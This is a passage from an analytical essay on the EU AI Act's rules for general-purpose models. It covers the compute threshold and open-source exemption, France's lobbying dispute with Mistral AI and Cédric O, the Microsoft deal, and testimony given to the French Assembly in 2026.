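where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Training a hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters, the size of Mistral's first, on 2 trillion tokens would take 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations, about 1/120 of the 10^25 threshold. Reaching the threshold would take roughly 238 trillion tokens. In *What's Missing from the EU AI Act*, published on Verfassungsblog in December 2023, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker thought that only GPT-4 and perhaps Gemini and one or two others had crossed it. The stricter tier therefore threatened Mistral's future models, but probably none it had already released.

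The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large, which the company released on 26 February 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 operations. That is 10% above the law's 10^25 threshold, but Epoch AI labels the estimate low-precision, so it cannot settle whether the model crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's more precise estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is 3.8 × 10^25.

Mistral's largest current model is Mistral Large 4, from October 2026. Mistral says it has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, the active parameters, for any one token. The formula should use the active number, so each token requires 6 × (49 × 10^9) = 2.94 × 10^11 operations, and the model passes the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. Its predecessor, Large 3, for which Mistral (2025) lists 41 billion active parameters, would have needed about 41 trillion.

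Mistral gave no token count when it launched Large 4, but the training compute can be estimated from the hardware. The company used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and training took roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. If each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, 60 days at full speed come to 4.9 × 10^25 operations. Large 4 would have passed the threshold if the chips averaged a little over 20% of their peak speed. Large training runs often reach 30% to 40%, so it probably did.

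Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. This supports France's request for regular updates, because a threshold meant for a handful of models would otherwise cover more than a hundred. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which is an argument for lowering the threshold rather than raising it. Hacker already considered models around 10^24 operations too risky for self-regulation, and cited an estimate that compliance at that level would add about 1% to development costs.

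### The open-source exemption

The Act frees developers of open-source models from two of the four main duties in Article 53. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters and license the model so that anyone can use, change and share it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

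This was a valuable concession for Mistral, which in 2023 had a small model that anyone could download. France, Germany and Italy had not asked for it in their joint paper, where they wanted a model card for every foundation model. The final law therefore requires less documentation for small open models than the three countries had proposed. The European AI Forum had come closer in October, when it proposed exempting open models from the outside tests required of closed ones.

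Hacker objected to the exemption because users can remove the safety features from a model they have downloaded. He wanted the EU to ban fully open releases of models above a performance level well below the Act's threshold.

The exemption is probably of little use for Large 4. Mistral released the model's weights in late October 2026, and Franzen had reported that they would come under a custom licence. A licence that restricts commercial use, for example, would not qualify. If the model is above the threshold, the licence does not affect its status.

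### France's last stand, December 2023 to February 2024

The member states' ambassadors planned to examine the deal on 15 December and approve it in January. France, Germany and Italy did not immediately endorse it. Barrot left the digital post on 11 January, so the French economy ministry finished the work without him.

Late that month, France was leading a group of countries that still wanted changes. Mangin reported in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* that France and Germany wanted to reopen the question of general-purpose AI. Some governments wanted a smaller role for the AI Office, and several asked for clarification on open source.

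The liberal FDP, a party in Germany's governing coalition, then dropped its objections, and on 30 January the digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that Germany would support the deal. Without Germany's population, France had little chance of assembling a blocking minority. France was the last important holdout until the ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. Bercy said France now supported the text "because we have been heard". Agence Europe reported three results that might justify the remark.

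The first was regular updating of the threshold. Article 51 tells the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no timetable. Members of the Parliament had also suggested updatable criteria, on 27 November, but the Parliament wanted them in the Act itself. Spain had earlier wanted the Commission to define the most powerful models after the law took effect. A figure in the law that the Commission can later change partly meets both positions. The definition of systemic risk stayed as it was in December.

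France also obtained a recital on business secrecy. Under Recital 107 of the published Act, the summary of training content should take trade secrets into account and be broad rather than technically detailed. This may help a developer who wants to reveal little about its data. But a recital only guides the interpretation of the articles, and Article 53 still contains the duty to publish a summary, which was already in the December deal.

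The remaining gain was a declaration to accompany the agreement. A source told Agence Europe that it met the wishes of "some of us". The declaration is not part of the Act and does not change developers' duties, so its value was mainly political. Another source said the text had changed little at the last minute, which suggests that eight weeks of resistance did little to change the rules on models. The French finance ministry also had good reason to present a retreat as a success.

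France may have gained more on police use of biometric identification, the other subject Barrot had named before the final trilogue. The negotiators settled the rules for models on 7 December, largely on the Parliament's terms. The next day the Council was in the stronger position, according to Agence Europe. It won exceptions that let police identify people in public in real time to prevent terrorist attacks or find victims and suspects of listed serious crimes. It also won an emergency procedure that lets police use tools that have not yet passed their assessment. The Council may have accepted most of the Parliament's terms on models in return for concessions on policing, since the model deal was still provisional when the talks on policing began. But other governments wanted those exceptions too, and neither the drafts nor the reports of the talks link the two subjects.

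### The law in late 2026

The rules for models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026, two months before Mistral launched Large 4. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce risks and restrict the model's sale. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

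The EU has been revising the Act. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported an agreement on 7 May that delayed parts of the law and still needed formal approval. The delays in the Commission's original proposal mainly concerned high-risk systems, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act changes aim to ease high-risk compliance pressure*. For general-purpose AI, the revision is partly stricter, since the European Commission says it gives the AI Office central oversight of systems built on such models.

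The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, has a different legal role from the code that France, Germany and Italy proposed. Their proposed code would have been compulsory, but it would have replaced the law's duties and carried no penalties at first. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and Mistral has signed it. Developers that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements, which Tech Policy Press expects to take considerably more effort. The Commission can fine developers that breach Article 53 or 55, whether or not they have signed.

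## Lobbying records, testimony and Mistral's later conduct

The French government got little of what it wanted on foundation models, but the drafts do not show why it took that position. Critics of Mistral say the company's lobbyists, led by a former digital minister, supplied it. There is good evidence that Mistral had access to powerful people, but much weaker evidence that this access changed French policy, and hardly any of the latter concerns Barrot.

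### Mistral's campaign in 2023

Mistral had remarkable access to officials for a company of 22 people. Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, to discuss generative AI, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Social Europe's *Big tech lobbying is derailing the AI act* reported that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer and put Cédric O in charge of EU relations. In September the French government set up an advisory committee on generative AI, whose members included O, Mensch and representatives of Google and Meta.

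Macron also invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and heard it announced at the highest level of the state the next. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a sign that the dinner influenced France's position on the AI Act. But the words it quotes do not mention the Act, and Polu did not work for Mistral. The announcement could have been about research money or computing power.

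O campaigned more openly. He, Airbus chairman René Obermann and venture capital investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg initiated an open letter that 150 European companies signed. It warned that developers of foundation models would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability. Barrot had only called the proposed rules "excessive", but O wrote that they would in effect prohibit European language models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*.

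Mensch's comparison of a foundation model to an engine without a use came late in the campaign. Willison posted it on 16 November 2023, two days before the joint paper, which rested on the same principle. The comparison is unlikely to have prompted the paper, despite the suggestive timing, because several governments had already opposed any rules for foundation models on 9 November, and three governments could hardly have agreed on a paper in two days.

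The argument was also older than Mistral. Minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained show that Microsoft asked the Commission in March 2023 to regulate the risks of applications rather than the technology itself. OpenAI had made the same case shortly before it released ChatGPT. French officials could therefore have taken the argument from American companies, or from the Commission's own 2021 proposal.

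### Cédric O and the conflict-of-interest complaints

O left the government in May 2022 and founded a consultancy, Nopeunteo, that July. Through it he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. His shares have reportedly earned him €23 million, but Mistral is a private company, so this is probably an estimate of the shares' value and not money he received.

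The centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of trying to weaken the Act, PYMNTS reported. France's ethics authority, the HATVP, must approve any private job a former minister takes within three years of leaving office. It had already stopped O from joining the technology company Atos because his department had supported the company, according to Observatoire des Multinationales' *Portes tournantes*.

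Those rules were harder to apply to Mistral. The criminal offence covers former ministers who join a company that they supervised, or dealt with on contracts, while in office. In *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024), HATVP reasoned that O could not have done either with the education company he was planning, because it did not yet exist. The same reasoning would apply to Mistral, which was also founded after he left office.

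HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) allowed O to join the board of Artefact, a digital consultancy, on condition that he did not lobby ministers who had served alongside him, his own former staff still in public posts, or the departments he had once relied on. The ban on approaching the departments ran until 20 May 2025. The ruling applies only to Artefact, but if the same terms covered his work for Mistral, they would have barred him from lobbying Le Maire, who had been in government with him, but not Barrot, who joined the government six weeks after O left. O could also have lobbied Macron, since the president is not a member of the government under French law. The terms would still have barred him from lobbying many of Barrot's officials, because they worked in departments that O had used.

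Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the HATVP forbade O to own shares in technology companies, but the two rulings above are narrower. The 2024 ruling bars him only from holding stakes in companies he had dealt with in office, though an earlier decision may have been stricter. In June 2024, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024), the authority confirmed that it had opened a file on him, which is not a finding of wrongdoing.

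Critics also accused O of changing his views to suit his employer. As a minister in 2022, he had told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with a different framework from America's. The National Assembly's committee of inquiry into digital dependence raised the accusation when he testified under oath on 13 May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he answered that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota). He said the original draft was balanced and the provisions he objected to only appeared in September 2023.

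That date is wrong for the duties on foundation models, which the Parliament had adopted in June 2023 and which his own open letter attacked. It fits the computing-power threshold better, since that came up in the autumn. His claim to consistency is still fairly credible. Someone can want more regulation and still want it to apply to uses, and in February 2022 he was already worried about rules that crowded out European companies. But O's belief in the position he argued for in 2023 did not remove his conflict of interest, since he also stood to profit from it.

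### The March 2024 investigation

On the eve of the Parliament's final vote, Corporate Europe Observatory published an investigation with LobbyControl in Germany and Observatoire des multinationales in France. It concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, together with the large American companies, had "captured" the making of the Act. All three groups campaign for tighter limits on corporate lobbying, so they were inclined to reach that conclusion, but their underlying records are still useful.

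Many of the records come from the group's November 2023 report, which used documents from the Swedish government and the Commission, along with meetings that members of the Parliament had declared. By then, senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff. Mensch later complained to the Assembly that American companies win because they have far more lobbyists in Brussels.

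The evidence on national governments is uneven. The table lists the evidence on each start-up from the investigation and the groups' joint statement, which Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) also published.

| Evidence | Aleph Alpha and Germany | Mistral and France |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with the national government | 12 at senior level, June to November 2023 | No count; a dinner with Macron |
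| Other access | Founder invited to a cabinet retreat in August 2023 | O and Mensch on the government's AI committee |
| Lobbying papers | Asked for rules on applications, not models | None cited |
| People | Founder lobbied in person | Former digital minister as lobbyist |

"Capture" normally means that the companies a law is supposed to regulate have come to control its content. The German evidence partly fits this definition. Aleph Alpha met the chancellor and the responsible ministers and asked in its papers for rules on applications only, and the German government took up the point. But the government also rejected the tiers that Aleph Alpha had accepted in October, which a government under the company's control would hardly have done.

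The French case has less evidence behind it. The groups show that Mistral had well-placed friends, but they have no document in which Mistral asks for something that France then demanded. Their investigation does not name Barrot or list any meeting with him or his office. The digital minister's staff probably did speak to the best-known AI start-up in Paris, since such meetings were part of their job. But a meeting would reveal little about who persuaded whom without a record of what people said.

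The investigation is weakest on the effect of the lobbying. The groups credit the French-German-Italian front with removing most of the Parliament's binding obligations, but the negotiators had moved away from uniform rules before the joint paper and later rejected its main demand. The groups' quotations from the companies are stronger evidence. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said that a lot of work near the end had brought significant improvements. Andrulis was plainly claiming some success, although a chief executive has as much reason as a ministry to present a partial defeat as a success.

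### The Microsoft deal

In late February 2024, a few weeks after the ambassadors had approved the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, one of the largest American companies. Mistral was the company France had most obviously been defending in the name of European independence. Under the deal, Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers.

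Green members of the Parliament asked the commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi had asked whether Microsoft's deal with Mistral was already in preparation during the talks on the Act. He reported that many people involved had noticed the American companies lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was doing their "dirty work". The French government denied knowing about the deal in advance, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's partnership with Mistral raises lobbying concerns in the EU*, and Mistral stressed its independence.

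In June, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Microsoft's president had described the investment talks as "some months of work". Even two months of talks would have begun in late December, when France was still withholding its approval, so they almost certainly overlapped with the dispute. They could also have overlapped with the joint paper of 18 November, but only if they lasted more than three months, which the remark does not establish.

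The theory that Mistral was a front has other problems. Microsoft's investment was about 4% of what Mistral had raised in December, a small reward, although access to Microsoft's servers and customers may have been worth more. The two companies also wanted somewhat different things. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft asked for rules that covered only the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy wanted no stricter tier at all, which was closer to Google's position. Microsoft would certainly have gained from the joint paper, whose exemption would also have covered American developers, but it didn't need a secret arrangement with Mistral for that.

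If the government's denial is true, French ministers were using their political influence to promote European independence while Mistral, the company most likely to benefit, negotiated with Microsoft without telling them. That would also be embarrassing for the government. However, the worst fears about the deal have not come true. Mensch told the Assembly in May 2026 that American venture capital firms held less than 30% of Mistral, that it had turned down offers to buy it, and that it planned to list its shares eventually.

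### Mistral under the Act

Later events have not borne out O's claim that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. By May 2026 Mistral had 1,000 employees and a valuation of €12 billion, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), the record of Mensch's sworn testimony. The company was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year and was spending €1 billion on research and development. It released Large 4 that October, when the duties for new models were already in force.

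Mensch told the deputies that Mistral had five people working on compliance. He called this tedious but "jouable" (doable) for a company of its size. Five people are 0.5% of Mistral's current staff but would have been almost a quarter of the 22 it had in 2023. This comparison is the best support in his testimony for the argument about fixed costs, though it overstates the effect of the AI Act. The five also deal with data protection and copyright law, and a company with one small open model would have fewer duties than Mistral has now.

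He worried more about people who had not yet started a company. He said the accumulation of rules would frighten them off to the United States and leave the market to large companies. But when a deputy asked him what made European regulation so heavy, he put the lack of a single market first, because Mistral had needed new legal entities, tax arrangements and employment contracts in about ten countries. O also ranked other problems above regulation, and told the committee that the main obstacle to European technology companies was money.

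O said the computing-power rule "n'a aucun sens" (makes no sense) but was not a problem for a company that had raised as much as Mistral. He was thinking of smaller companies, though few of them could afford a training run above the threshold today. He expected such training to become easier, which would strengthen his objection unless the Commission raised the threshold. He also told the deputies that developers above the threshold must ask for authorisation, but they only have to notify the Commission. When the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked which articles caused trouble, he couldn't remember.

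Chatelain then said that the Act had not stopped Mistral from developing very well. O replied that Mistral was older than the Act, and that whether anyone could have founded it afterwards was a very good question. It is a good question, because nobody knew what duties Mistral would face when investors backed it in the spring of 2023. But O had already given the committee a counterexample. He said that a month earlier the AI researcher Yann LeCun had raised €1 billion within weeks for a new start-up that was little more than an idea. Investors were evidently still willing to back an ambitious European AI company after the duties had begun to apply. O thought that LeCun would probably fail, and that his next funding round would have to come from outside Europe.

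Mistral has followed the rules while trying to loosen them. It signed the code of practice in 2025, but in July of that year Mensch and other European executives signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause on major parts of the Act. In a policy playbook, Mistral calls for fast-track compliance. In August 2026 the company declared in Germany's lobbying register that it wanted the Act applied with little bureaucracy (Lobbyregister, *Nationale Umsetzung AI Act*, 2026). O, who now runs a company that makes educational AI for children, told the deputies that he regretted the delay to the high-risk rules, even though those rules would not be good for his business.

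Mistral's growth is strong evidence against the claim that any binding duty would have stopped a European champion. It is weaker evidence about the Parliament's text of June 2023, which would have put the full list of duties on a company that had just hired its first employee. Mistral coped with a milder law, but nobody knows how it would have coped with the Parliament's version. The Commission has also had only a few months to enforce the milder law.

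In early 2024 Europe had several AI start-ups that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google. A year later only Mistral was left, and well-funded rivals in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, according to Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025). Those failures are poor evidence against the Act, since its duties for models had not yet begun and Britain is outside the EU. At most, the prospect of the rules may have discouraged some investors. Mistral's success is also poor evidence that the duties are manageable, because it had celebrated founders and exceptional funding, and by 2026 it was earning about a fifth of its software revenue from public bodies. A founder without those advantages might find the same duties much harder, and one who gave up before starting would not appear in any figures.

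### Gaps in the records and the testimony

Much of what happened in 2023 left no public record. Lora Verheecke, a researcher on corporate lobbying, obtained a list of Mistral's meetings with the Commission's digital department, and later the minutes of a meeting on 1 March 2024, which took place too late to explain the joint paper. In a third request, *Meeting with Mistral AI on 15th November 2023*, she asked for the minutes and all correspondence related to a meeting between Mistral and Belgium's representation to the EU three days before that paper. The public page shows no answer. Belgium was about to take over the Council presidency from Spain, so Mistral had good reason to meet its diplomats.

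Records of this kind include companies' formal meetings with commissioners but not a former minister's phone calls to an old colleague, so they can understate O's influence. They can also overstate the influence of companies with many routine meetings, because a courtesy visit counts the same as a decisive negotiation. They don't show whether officials already agreed with a lobbyist before the meeting.

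The testimony has different weaknesses. Mensch runs Mistral and O helped found it, and both spoke two and a half years after the dispute. The committee was investigating digital dependence, so Chatelain asked O only briefly about his change of role, and nobody asked Mensch about the 2023 campaign. Nobody mentioned Barrot at either hearing. Mensch and O are most credible when their statements hurt their own case, such as Mensch's remark that compliance is doable and O's that the threshold is no problem for Mistral. The instructions that Paris sent to its negotiators in Brussels in autumn 2023, and any correspondence between Mistral and Barrot's office, would be better evidence of who shaped the French position.
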